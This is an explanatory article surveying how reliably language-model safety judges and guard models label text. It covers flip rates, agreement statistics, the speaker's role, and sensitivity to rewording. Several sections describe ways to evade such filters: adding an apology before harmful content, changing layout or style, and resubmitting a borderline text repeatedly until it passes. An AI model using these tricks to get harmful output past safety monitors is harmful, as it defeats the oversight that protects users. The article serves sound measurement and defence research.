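# How reliably language models judge the safety of text, and how the speaker's role changes the verdict

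## What a safety judge does and how its reliability is measured

A safety judge is a language model that reads a text together with a safety standard and returns a verdict, most often "safe" or "unsafe". The text may be a user's question to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or a whole conversation. Companies use safety judges to filter what goes into and comes out of their chatbots, and researchers use them to measure how often other models produce something harmful. Both uses usually involve far more text than human reviewers could read, so no one checks most of the labels. A judge's labels can be reliable in one sense but not in another, since a judge can give a text the same label every time and still disagree with most people about it.

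### What goes in and what comes out

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Meta model of that name, describes a judge's input in four parts. The first is a policy, the written rules the judge applies, which some papers call a rubric. Llama Guard's policy consists of numbered categories of harm, each with a plain description of what is safe and what is not. The second part is the conversation. The third is an instruction to assess either the user's messages or those of the agent, the AI system in the conversation, elsewhere often called the assistant. Llama Guard treats these as two separate tasks. The fourth part specifies the format of the answer.

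Llama Guard outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", and it follows "unsafe" with a line listing the codes of the violated categories. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it produces one, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first word can serve as a score between 0 and 1. The operator can choose the score at which a text is flagged. A service for children might set a lower threshold than a service for crime novelists.

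Other judges let the developer choose the form of the answer. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, a judge released in October 2025, offers a 0 or 1, a category code, or a fuller record with rule numbers, a short rationale and a confidence level in words. A confidence of "high" is less informative than a probability, because nobody can compare it with an observed frequency until someone defines which frequency "high" stands for. The rationale also needs some caution, because OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt.

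### General-purpose judges and guard models

Any capable language model can act as a general-purpose judge if its prompt contains a policy and asks for a verdict. A guard model is fine-tuned to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *RePolicy* (2026) compares 19 existing systems, including the general-purpose models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and the guard models Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard.

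Those four guards work with predefined categories of harm. Newer ones read a policy at run time, and gpt-oss-safeguard is the standard example. It takes a policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns its conclusion. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with older classifiers, which are not given the policy and must infer its rules from thousands of examples that developers have labeled according to it. Developers have to retrain such a classifier to change the rules, whereas with gpt-oss-safeguard they can edit the policy. The guide recommends that the policy include instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and permitted content, and examples from near the boundary, and that it run to 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

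The two types of guard overlap more than their names suggest. Llama Guard also receives its categories in the prompt, and Inan and colleagues trained it to apply only the categories listed there. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". They report some success with policies the model was not trained on.

Evidence is mixed on whether guards are more accurate than general-purpose models. In its own test, OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under every policy. OpenAI reported 46.3 percent for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard and 43.6 percent for the smaller, compared with 43.2 percent for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking and 32.5 percent for the larger of the two models from which it had built the guards. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues,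 2026) found a much larger gap in favor of a general-purpose model. In that test, models had to identify the exact set of violated rules in 1,000 conversations paired with long policies. When each rule stood alone, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard found the exact set in 38.6 percent of cases and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 in 54.0 percent. When the rules had exceptions and conditions, the guard's score fell to 2.0 percent and GPT-5.5's to 35.3 percent.

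Most of that collapse came from how the task was presented to the guard. When Zhang and colleagues presented one rule at a time, with the relevant context sorted beforehand, the guard's exact matches on the same interdependent rules rose to 42.3 percent. Their reference labels came from votes among other language models, with experts reviewing a sample. On a less demanding task, a model without guard training can do about as well as a guard. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 90.3 for Gemma-4-26B, which has no guard training, and 90.5 for a baseline called SafeGuard-20B, apparently the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. F1 combines the share of violations a judge catches with the share of its flags that are right. Knowing that a model was trained as a guard therefore does little to predict how well it will do under a given policy.

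### Where the labels end up

Much of the research on judges concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that an attacker has reworked so that a model complies with a request it would normally refuse. These studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, that a judge counts as successful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that papers on attacks report this rate as a measure of strength, papers on defences report it as a measure of robustness, and benchmarks rank models by it, although the judges used apply different definitions of success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the judge as a measuring instrument that stands in for a criterion, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response broke a company's policy. They add that jailbreak studies seldom write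 that criterion down.

Developers use the same method on their own products. OpenAI has language models grade the responses of each new model and publishes the share that the graders did not find unsafe. Judges' labels also end up in training data. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a paper on safety training, uses GPT-4o as its safety judge and notes that other groups build safety datasets with such judges. Models later trained on those datasets can learn the judges' errors.

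Live filtering also has limits on time and cost. In domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers tuned to miss as little as possible. Only the content they flag goes to Safety Reasoner, the company's internal counterpart of gpt-oss-safeguard. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of total compute in some recent launches. For some risks, OpenAI still recommends the older approach of training a classifier on tens of thousands of good examples, which can outperform a model that reasons from the policy.

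### Four things that "reliable" can mean

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a judge can give identical input a different label on each run. A flip is a change in the judge's label between two presentations of the same text. The rerun rate is the share of labels that flip when the input is exactly the same, and it is the baseline for every other flip rate. For example, if 4 percent of labels flip on an identical rerun and 6 percent flip after a harmless rewording, the rewording accounts for about two of those six percentage points.

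A judge's verdict should not depend on irrelevant features of a response, such as whether it is wordy or apologetic. But a stable verdict is not enough to show that a judge is reliable, because a judge that calls everything safe never changes its verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore sets two requirements. The verdict must hold when an edit leaves the relevant property alone, and it must change when a small edit alters that property. Seven judges in four domains scored 0.945 on the first requirement and only 0.319 on the second.

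A judge can give consistent scores that agree poorly with people's. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the identical score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3 percent. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average of nine human raters. Disagreement among the raters cannot explain these low correlations, since any two raters correlated at 0.967 on average. LLaMA consistently scored too generously, by 23 points. The study concerned the quality of answers rather than safety, and the models are old and small, so the gap between consistency and agreement may differ in size for other judges, but it remains possible. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) studied safety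 judges and found that those that agreed more closely with humans were not necessarily more resistant to irrelevant features.

A judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often humans judge the texts unsafe. For example, about eight in ten of the texts it scores at 0.8 should be unsafe. A judge can be poorly calibrated even when all its labels are correct. Suppose a judge gives every unsafe text a probability of 0.99 and every safe text 0.6, and the threshold for labeling a text unsafe is 0.8. All its labels are correct, but none of the texts scored at 0.6 are unsafe, when about six in ten should be.

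Researchers do not use consistent terms for these questions. In Tiwari's paper, "self-consistency" means identical scores on identical input. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, use the word to mean giving the same verdict on translations and paraphrases of a response, which is the question about irrelevant changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides reliability differently and includes whether several judges make errors independently, which matters when their verdicts are combined by vote.

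### Error rates and Cohen's kappa

To measure agreement with people, researchers take the human label as the reference and count two kinds of error. The false negative rate is the share of texts unsafe by the human label that the judge calls safe. The false positive rate is the share of texts safe by the human label that the judge calls unsafe. Here is an invented example with 1,000 texts:

| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe | Total |
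|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Judge: safe | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The judge and the human agree on 90 percent of the texts, calling 50 unsafe and 850 safe. But the judge missed 50 of the 100 texts the human labeled unsafe, a false negative rate of 50 percent. It also flagged 50 of the 900 texts the human labeled safe, a false positive rate of about 5.6 percent. A program that always printed "safe" would also agree with the human on 90 percent of the texts, even though it would miss all 100 unsafe ones.

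Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two labelled independently, each using "unsafe" as often as they actually did. In the example, each calls 10 percent of the texts unsafe. By chance they would both say "unsafe" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the texts and both say "safe" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level, which is what the program that always prints "safe" gets.

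Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on how common unsafe texts are. If the invented judge keeps its error rates but only 10 of the 1,000 texts are unsafe, it catches 5 of them and raises 55 false alarms. Agreement rises to 94 percent, while kappa drops to about 0.13. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found this pattern in real data. The judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts across six languages 98.67 percent of the time on responses in regulated fields such as finance, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two labellers, was 0.09. They mostly read such cases as a sign that one label dominates and the raw agreement means little, but they grant that the skew can also lower the coefficient when judges do agree. They recommend reporting both numbers. For safety work, one would also want the two error rates. *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, for example, cites human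 agreement of about 80 percent in favour of GPT-4o, but that figure doesn't show how many of the disagreements were missed harms.

The error rates also determine what happens to a published total. If α is the true share of successful attacks, the expected attack success rate is, as Chouldechova and colleagues write it,

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where FPR is the false positive rate and TPR, the true positive rate, is one minus the false negative rate. The invented judge gets the total right in the first set of texts, 10 percent, only because 50 misses cancel 50 false alarms. In the second set it reports 6 percent where the truth is 1 percent.

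A judge's errors can also distort comparisons between systems, even when the judge is equally accurate on each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both give in to half of all attacks, and a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each. The first system scores 0.46 if the judge catches 76 percent of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16 percent of the failed ones. The second scores 0.60 if the judge catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

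A false success becomes more likely with repeated attempts when a single flagged response is enough for an attack to count as successful. If all K responses are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of a false success is 1 − (1 − f)^K, where f is the judge's false positive rate (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026). With a 1 percent false positive rate and 100 responses, the chance is about 63 percent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) discounted reported success rates by the share of a judge's flags that were correct. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest, a method that tries many variants of a prompt, was the weakest after this correction.

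Error rates can differ between speakers as well as between systems. The role effect is the change in a judge's labels when only the speaker changes. Inan and colleagues observe that users mostly ask for information and agents mostly provide it, so a policy may hold them to different standards. A user who types "You can open that lock with a bent hairpin?" is asking a question, while an agent that writes the same words as a statement has told someone how to do it. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide labels spam that appears in a text separately from requests to write it, so a user who asks for a bulk sales message with ten links gets a clean label for the first and a spam label for the second. But where a policy sets the same standard for everyone, a label that changes with the speaker is an error. Judges also confuse who is making a claim. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 treated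 claims a chatbot had attributed to others, or had denied, as the chatbot's own.

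## Repeated runs and several judges: how often the same text gets a different label

The simplest test of a judge is to give it the same text and policy twice. Any change of label then comes from the judge or from the computers it runs on. A disagreement between two judges is harder to interpret, because they may have read the same policy differently.

### One judge, several runs

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had 11 language models judge which of two chatbot answers was safer, or whether they were tied, on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation, and then repeated the task. All the judges ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always chooses its most probable next token. Six of them changed fewer than 1 percent of their votes, Command R and GPT-4o mini each changed 1.6 percent, GPT-4o changed 3.1 percent, Llama 3 70B changed 4.2 percent, and GPT-4 Turbo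 changed 5.7 percent. Larger models did not consistently change fewer votes than smaller ones.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but some newer ones change their labels about as often. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran each of five judges three times at temperature 0 on records of AI agents at work, as the baseline for their study of reworded policies, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Two runs disagreed on 6.8 percent of records for GPT-5.4-mini, 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 1.1 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous records, which may have raised the rates.

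Studies count flips in different ways, so their rates are hard to compare. For example, a judge might call a text unsafe in nine runs out of ten. Weng and colleagues report how often two runs disagree, which for this text would be 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, counts the runs that depart from the majority label, which would be 10 percent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) counts the items whose label changed at least once in five passes, and the chance of that would be 1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵, or about 41 percent.

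Verdicts flip mostly when the choice is close. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two good answers on 29 general tasks, 50 times each. At temperature 1, which makes the output partly random, an average of 13.6 percent of runs differed from the majority verdict; the rate was 2.9 percent on the 14 steadiest tasks and 23.6 percent on the other 15. At temperature 0, the overall rates fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some flips may reflect a preference for the first or second position.

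*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shows the clustering more directly, though again outside safety. Its judge, Jev, returns a probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. About 3 percent of Jev's verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once in five passes, and all the changes were on items with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If a judge's labels differ between two runs on 5 percent of texts, it may therefore be giving the same label every time on 90 percent of texts and choosing at random between two labels on the other 10 percent.

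Total scores change much less between runs than single labels do, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In *Safer or Luckier?*, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7 percent of its votes, but the share of comparisons that each chatbot won changed by only 0.5 percent. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for chatbots that handle images, found nearly constant average scores when its judge scored the same answers three times. Stable averages help a benchmark but not a filter, which blocks or allows each message based on its label. If a filter flags a borderline text in nine runs out of ten and the runs are independent, someone who submits it ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting it through at least once.

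Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes labels more consistent, but it cannot correct an error that a judge makes on every run. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6 percent of the time, and a vote among 11 runs matched it 95 percent of the time.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature 0 a model picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, but the scores can still vary slightly between runs. Computers round intermediate results, so a total depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

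A judge's label can depend on how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests affects how it divides up the sums, so two identical requests can give different results. Rounding alone does not explain the difference, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, because the same computation on the same batch can give the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributed the difference to batching in September 2025, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats this as the main explanation.

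The differences are tiny, so they change a label only when two options have almost the same score. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain the changed votes in their results this way, and add that a changed vote may mean the judge found the two answers about equally safe. A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict has more chances to diverge, because each token depends on those before it and one early near-tie can lead to a different argument.

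Engineers can remove most of this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 32-bit arithmetic largely solves the problem, whereas the commonly used 16-bit formats do not. Another remedy is software that gives the same result however requests are batched, though it runs somewhat slower. People who use a judge through a company's servers usually cannot choose either option, so they have to measure for themselves how often the label changes between runs.

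### Several judges on the same text

Replacing the judge changes far more labels than running the same judge again. In the study by Weng and colleagues, pairs of judges disagreed on 12 to 37 percent of records, while rerunning a judge changed at most 6.8 percent of its verdicts. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven safety judges on the same responses. Cohen's kappa was 0.668 for the closest pair it highlights, SorryBench and AILuminate, and 0.033 for StrongReject and a judge based on Claude. Agreement was particularly poor on attacks that break a harmful request into smaller parts.

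In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators to 1,040 responses that two Llama models gave to jailbreak attempts. All eight agreed on 89 percent of the responses, judging 918 attempts failures and 10 successes. But one of the eight only searches for refusal phrases, so all 918 failures must have contained such a phrase, which made them easy to judge. The evaluators split on the remaining 112 responses, which included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator counted as successful attacks.

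Some of the disagreements between judges came from different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged it for violence, while two other evaluators did not count it as misinformation. Other disagreements came from plain errors, such as when the moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. On one judge's scale from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 percent when scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3 percent when only 5s did.

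These differences can reverse a comparison between two models. By the moderation tool's labels, attacks succeeded on 3.5 percent of Llama-2 responses and 7.7 percent of Llama-3 responses. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge of jailbreaks, put Llama-2 at 4.4 percent and Llama-3 at 1.9 percent, although that gap was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The annotator found similar rates, 4.2 percent for Llama-2 and 5.0 percent for Llama-3.

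### Six judges, six languages and six criteria

Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined disagreement in more detail by asking several questions about each answer. They started with 356 prompts, of which 300 asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a credit card. The other 56 concerned explicit harms, including violence, self-harm and crime. They generated the answers with GPT-4o-mini, then used Google Translate to translate the prompts and answers from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

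Six judges then gave a yes or no on six criteria: whether the answer was safe, was helpful, refused the request, gave enough warnings, explained itself, and handled cultural details properly. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Command-A, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had no reference labels to give the judges or to score them against.

Besides each judge's self-consistency across translations and paraphrases, the study measures cross-consistency, the agreement of different judges on the same answer in the same language. For both, the researchers report raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha,

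α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha has the same scale as kappa, and a negative value means that labellers disagree more than chance would predict. Here is cross-consistency for the English answers:

| Criterion | Regulated advice: alpha | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Explicit harm: alpha | Explicit harm: raw agreement |
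|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.04 | 73.8% | 0.60 | 92.0% |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 90.1% | 0.78 | 90.2% |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 95.5% |
| Warnings | 0.13 | 82.2% | 0.52 | 80.6% |
| Explanation | 0.54 | 77.1% | 0.52 | 77.2% |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 | 85.4% | 0.03 | 53.8% |

Judges agreed best on what they could see directly in the text, such as whether a response refused an explicitly harmful request. Their agreement on safety for explicit harm, measured by alpha, was about 0.6 in English, French and Arabic, 0.56 in Farsi, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. They agreed no better than chance on whether regulated advice was safe, with alpha between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language. The published French and Farsi figures for regulated advice are identical on all six criteria, so one set may be a copying error.

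Individual judges were more consistent with themselves than with each other. The judges' alphas for safety across the six languages ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 on regulated advice and from 0.37 to 0.80 on explicit harm. GPT-4o-mini, which was judging answers it had written itself, has no alpha for regulated advice because it gave every answer the same safety label in every language.

Language had a larger effect on the guard model Llama Guard 4, which the researchers ran on the prompts alone. It labeled 64 percent of the regulated-advice prompts safe in English, but 30 percent in Hindi and 32 percent in Telugu. Machine translation can change a prompt's meaning, but that alone seems unlikely to have halved the share of safe labels.

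The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each regulated-advice answer in ten ways, and alpha for safety ranged from 0.08 to 0.65 across these paraphrases. These results need more caution because some of the rewrites changed more than the wording. One version praised more strongly, another hedged, and another cut the answer to one or two sentences. A shortened answer can lose its explanation, and a judge should then change its verdict on explanation. This may be why alpha for explanation was only 0.24 to 0.47 across paraphrases but 0.63 to 0.97 across translations of the same answers.

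The judges also ran at their default temperatures, and the study doesn't report how often a judge changed its label when rerun on the same text. Some of the apparent sensitivity to language and wording may therefore be random variation between runs.

### Is regulated advice harder to judge than violence?

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that language models are poor judges of safety in regulated advice and better at recognizing explicit harm. The gap in alpha is large, but much of the raw disagreement comes from one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it, and agreed with the other judges on safety only 45 percent of the time. The paper's pairwise averages imply that the other five agreed with one another about 93 percent of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement was still low, because they called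 nearly everything safe.

Haiku may have been right. The judges' instructions listed advice in regulated domains, "where bad guidance can have negative consequences", among the things that "unsafe" can mean. Haiku applied that clause broadly. The other five may have overlooked it or judged a particular piece of advice harmless, which the word "can" allows. Without a reference label, the study can't establish which reading is right.

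The explicit-harm prompts were also an easier test than their subject suggests, because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused them or gave standard disclaimers. The judges were largely agreeing that a refusal is safe, which is weak evidence of how they would label an answer that did contain instructions for violence.

Tests with reference labels give mixed support to the claim. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the stronger classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, reached F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.78 on physical harm and sexual content. On harmful advice and illicit acts, scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.42. Large and small models both did worse on these two categories, and the paper suggests that the cause is the category definitions rather than the models' ability.

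*ExpGuard* (2026) reports evidence to the contrary. With thresholds that allowed 1 percent false positives, two versions of the guard model Aegis caught 43.5 and 46.0 percent of harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law. On public safety benchmarks they caught only 22.9 and 24.7 percent.

Explicit rules and specialized training both seem to help. In *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), general-purpose models scored very well on four EU financial regulations, and almost all models did worse on the policies of private platforms such as Reddit than on formal laws. Guard models did badly on the same benchmark, where Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 28 out of 100. *FinGuard* (2026) trained a guard for financial compliance that scored 93 on account and payment violations in the paper's own benchmark, compared with 81 to 82 on general safety benchmarks.

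These tests use different texts and policies from the six-judge comparison, so none directly repeats it. But they make it unlikely that regulated fields are inherently harder to judge. The subject probably matters less than how precisely the policy defines a violation and whether the judge has learned rules of that kind.

### Agreement without a reference label

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share their errors. Suppose three judges each mislabel 20 percent of texts. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.8 percent of the texts. If they make the same errors, all three are wrong on the same 20 percent, and they agree on every text. A study that only counts disagreements would make the second group look more reliable.

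Disagreement is just as hard to interpret when a policy doesn't settle a case. In one example from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was given a woman's finances and predicted in a single sentence that her credit score was between 700 and 750. Gemini labeled the English answer safe but labeled the Hindi translation unsafe for giving no explanation or disclaimer. If the translation was faithful, one of those labels must be wrong, and a human annotator agreed with "unsafe". If two different judges had given the two labels, both might have been defensible, because the instructions asked for "enough" warnings without saying when an answer needs one.

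## Experiments that reword the text or the policy

Rerunning a judge shows how much its labels vary when the input stays the same. To find out what else affects the labels, researchers edit the response, the policy or the background facts that the judge receives. Only some of these edits should change the label.

### Apologies, fake sources and answer order

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether superficial features of an answer, which they call artifacts, affect how safe a judge finds it. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, sexually explicit material, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five chatbots answered them, giving 2,303 pairs of answers, and human experts marked the safer answer in each pair. The 1,152 pairs about child sexual abuse had two annotators each, not the three that most descriptions of the data mention, and the two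 agreed 97 percent of the time.

The researchers edited the answers in four ways. In one, they added an apology to the start, such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", and left the rest unchanged, so one edited answer apologized and then gave a set of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. In the others, they cited a made-up source, added a closing offer of help, or had a language model restate the answer at greater length. In a fifth test, they swapped the order in which the judge saw the two answers. Safe answers often contain apologies, citations and offers of other help, so a judge may have learned to associate these with safety even when the harmful text is still there.

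In the first of two experiments, called tie detection, the judge compares an answer with its own edited copy. The edit is meant to have no bearing on safety, so the correct verdict is a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the edited copy wins minus the percentage it loses. The second experiment, win-rate shift, uses answers from two different chatbots. The researchers edit all the answers from one chatbot and measure the change in how often it wins. Here are the lowest and highest results among the 11 judges, in percentage points:

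| Edit | Tie detection | Win-rate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Answer order | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |
| Fake source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer of help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

A positive number means that the judge favored the edited answer or, for answer order, the answer it saw first.

Apologies had the largest effect in tie detection. Nine of the 11 judges favored the apologetic copy, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. Command R favored the copy without the apology, and only Command R Plus was close to neutral. The effect was smaller when the answers came from different chatbots, but it could still reverse a close comparison. A chatbot that won half its comparisons under GPT-4 Turbo would win about 65 percent if all its answers opened with an apology. Rerunning the same comparisons moved win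 rates by at most 0.6 points.

Most judges recognized identical answers as a tie, but answer order mattered more when the answers differed. In comparisons between chatbots, Claude 3 Haiku favored the second answer by 29 points and Llama 3 70B favored the first by 18. Researchers can correct for this by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did in their other tests. The effect of apologies is harder to correct for because they are part of the answer.

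Longer wording and offers of help hardly affected the comparisons between chatbots. Earlier studies found that judges favor long answers, but those answers often said more, whereas here the content stayed the same. Most judges slightly marked down answers with fake sources, and Command R did so strongly in tie detection. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treat this as a bias and leave its cause open. But a false citation can make a conspiracy theory more convincing, so a judge may be right to mark the answer down.

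Agreement with human annotators did not predict resistance to these edits. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, at 71 percent, yet answer order shifted its results by 18 points. Command R Plus and Command R both had the lowest agreement, at 62 percent, but Command R Plus resisted every edit except answer order, while Command R was among the models most affected in tie detection. Model size did not predict resistance either. In three of the five model families, the smaller model was less affected by answer order in comparisons between chatbots.

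Ordinary test data can hide this weakness. If most safe answers in a dataset contain an apology and few unsafe ones do, a judge that only looks for apologies will usually agree with the annotators. It will fail on data where harmful answers also open with an apology.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. One jury had the larger model from each family and another had the smaller ones. For the third, they picked Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two had opposite biases about answer order. All three juries agreed with people 70 or 71 percent of the time, about as often as the best single judges. The hand-picked jury was the most robust, but apologies and answer order still affected it. A vote cancels biases only when they point in different directions, and two of that jury's three members strongly favored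 apologies in tie detection. The researchers suggest asking judges narrower questions instead, such as whether an answer contains misinformation.

### Writing style and page layout

Guard models can make similar errors when they label one response at a time. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the responses could raise a judge's false negative rate by as much as 0.24. They tested Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and the HarmBench classifier on 300 examples from JailbreakBench, which researchers often use to compare judges.

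If half the responses in a jailbreak study are harmful, a rise of 0.24 in the judge's false negative rate lowers the reported attack success rate by 12 percentage points, provided the false positive rate stays the same. A chatbot could therefore seem safer after an update that changed only its writing style. Deliberate attacks can cause even more errors, and Eiras and colleagues report that some judges under attack labeled every harmful response safe.

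Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested newer general-purpose models. Their software edits benchmark responses and checks whether a judge still gives the expected label. The team, from the research organization RAND, applied it to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Two of the benchmarks contain harmful requests: HarmBench, and FORTRESS, which covers risks to national security and public safety. The four judges' average scores were:

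| Change to the response | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeated input) | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Extra blank lines, spaces or indentation | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite that reverses the correct label | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout disturbs judges more than wording does, but their results support this on HarmBench and not on FORTRESS. On HarmBench, layout changes lowered judges' scores below those for repeated input, but paraphrases did not. On FORTRESS, paraphrases and longer versions lowered scores more than layout changes did. On a third benchmark, where judges grade school essays, scores after layout changes were on average no lower than for repeated input. The HarmBench and FORTRESS patterns are both uncertain because the researchers selected only ten responses from each benchmark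 to keep costs down, so a single label can move a judge's score by as much as ten points.

When edits reversed the correct label for a response, judges on average gave the new label only half the time in FORTRESS and under two-thirds of the time in HarmBench. A language model wrote these edits, so some may have been less clear-cut than intended, although the human reviewer accepted them all without changes.

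On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, the researchers edited 16 records to introduce violations and 16 to remove them. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the violations and wrongly flagged one of the compliant records. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two and wrongly flagged four. Both were 81 percent accurate overall, but a company that replaced one with the other would get a different mix of mistakes.

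### The same policy in different words

A policy is also a piece of text, and two people who write down the same rule will word it differently. In their study of reworded policies, Weng and colleagues set out three principles for a safety judge:

- Its labels should stay the same when the policy says the same thing in other words.
- Its labels should change in the expected direction when the policy becomes stricter or more lenient.
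- Any remaining instability should fall on cases that people also find ambiguous.

The first two principles work as a pair, because a judge that ignored the policy would satisfy the first and fail the second.

Weng and colleagues drew 500 records of AI agents at work from two benchmarks. They took 300 from ASSEBench, where each safety record has one human label under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. They called a record clear if the two labels matched and ambiguous if they differed, and chose 150 of each, although only about 10 percent of the benchmark is ambiguous. The other 200 records came from R-Judge, which covers 27 risk scenarios and has one human label per record. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and the other judges worked on samples of 200 to 300.

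The policy listed six kinds of unsafe behavior, such as helping with illegal activity or taking a consequential action that the user had not verified. A language model rewrote the policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning. For the rule "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization", one rewrite uses the passive voice. Another changes the vocabulary: the agent "is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent". The third puts the exception first, so that sharing is acceptable with verified authorization and is otherwise a violation.

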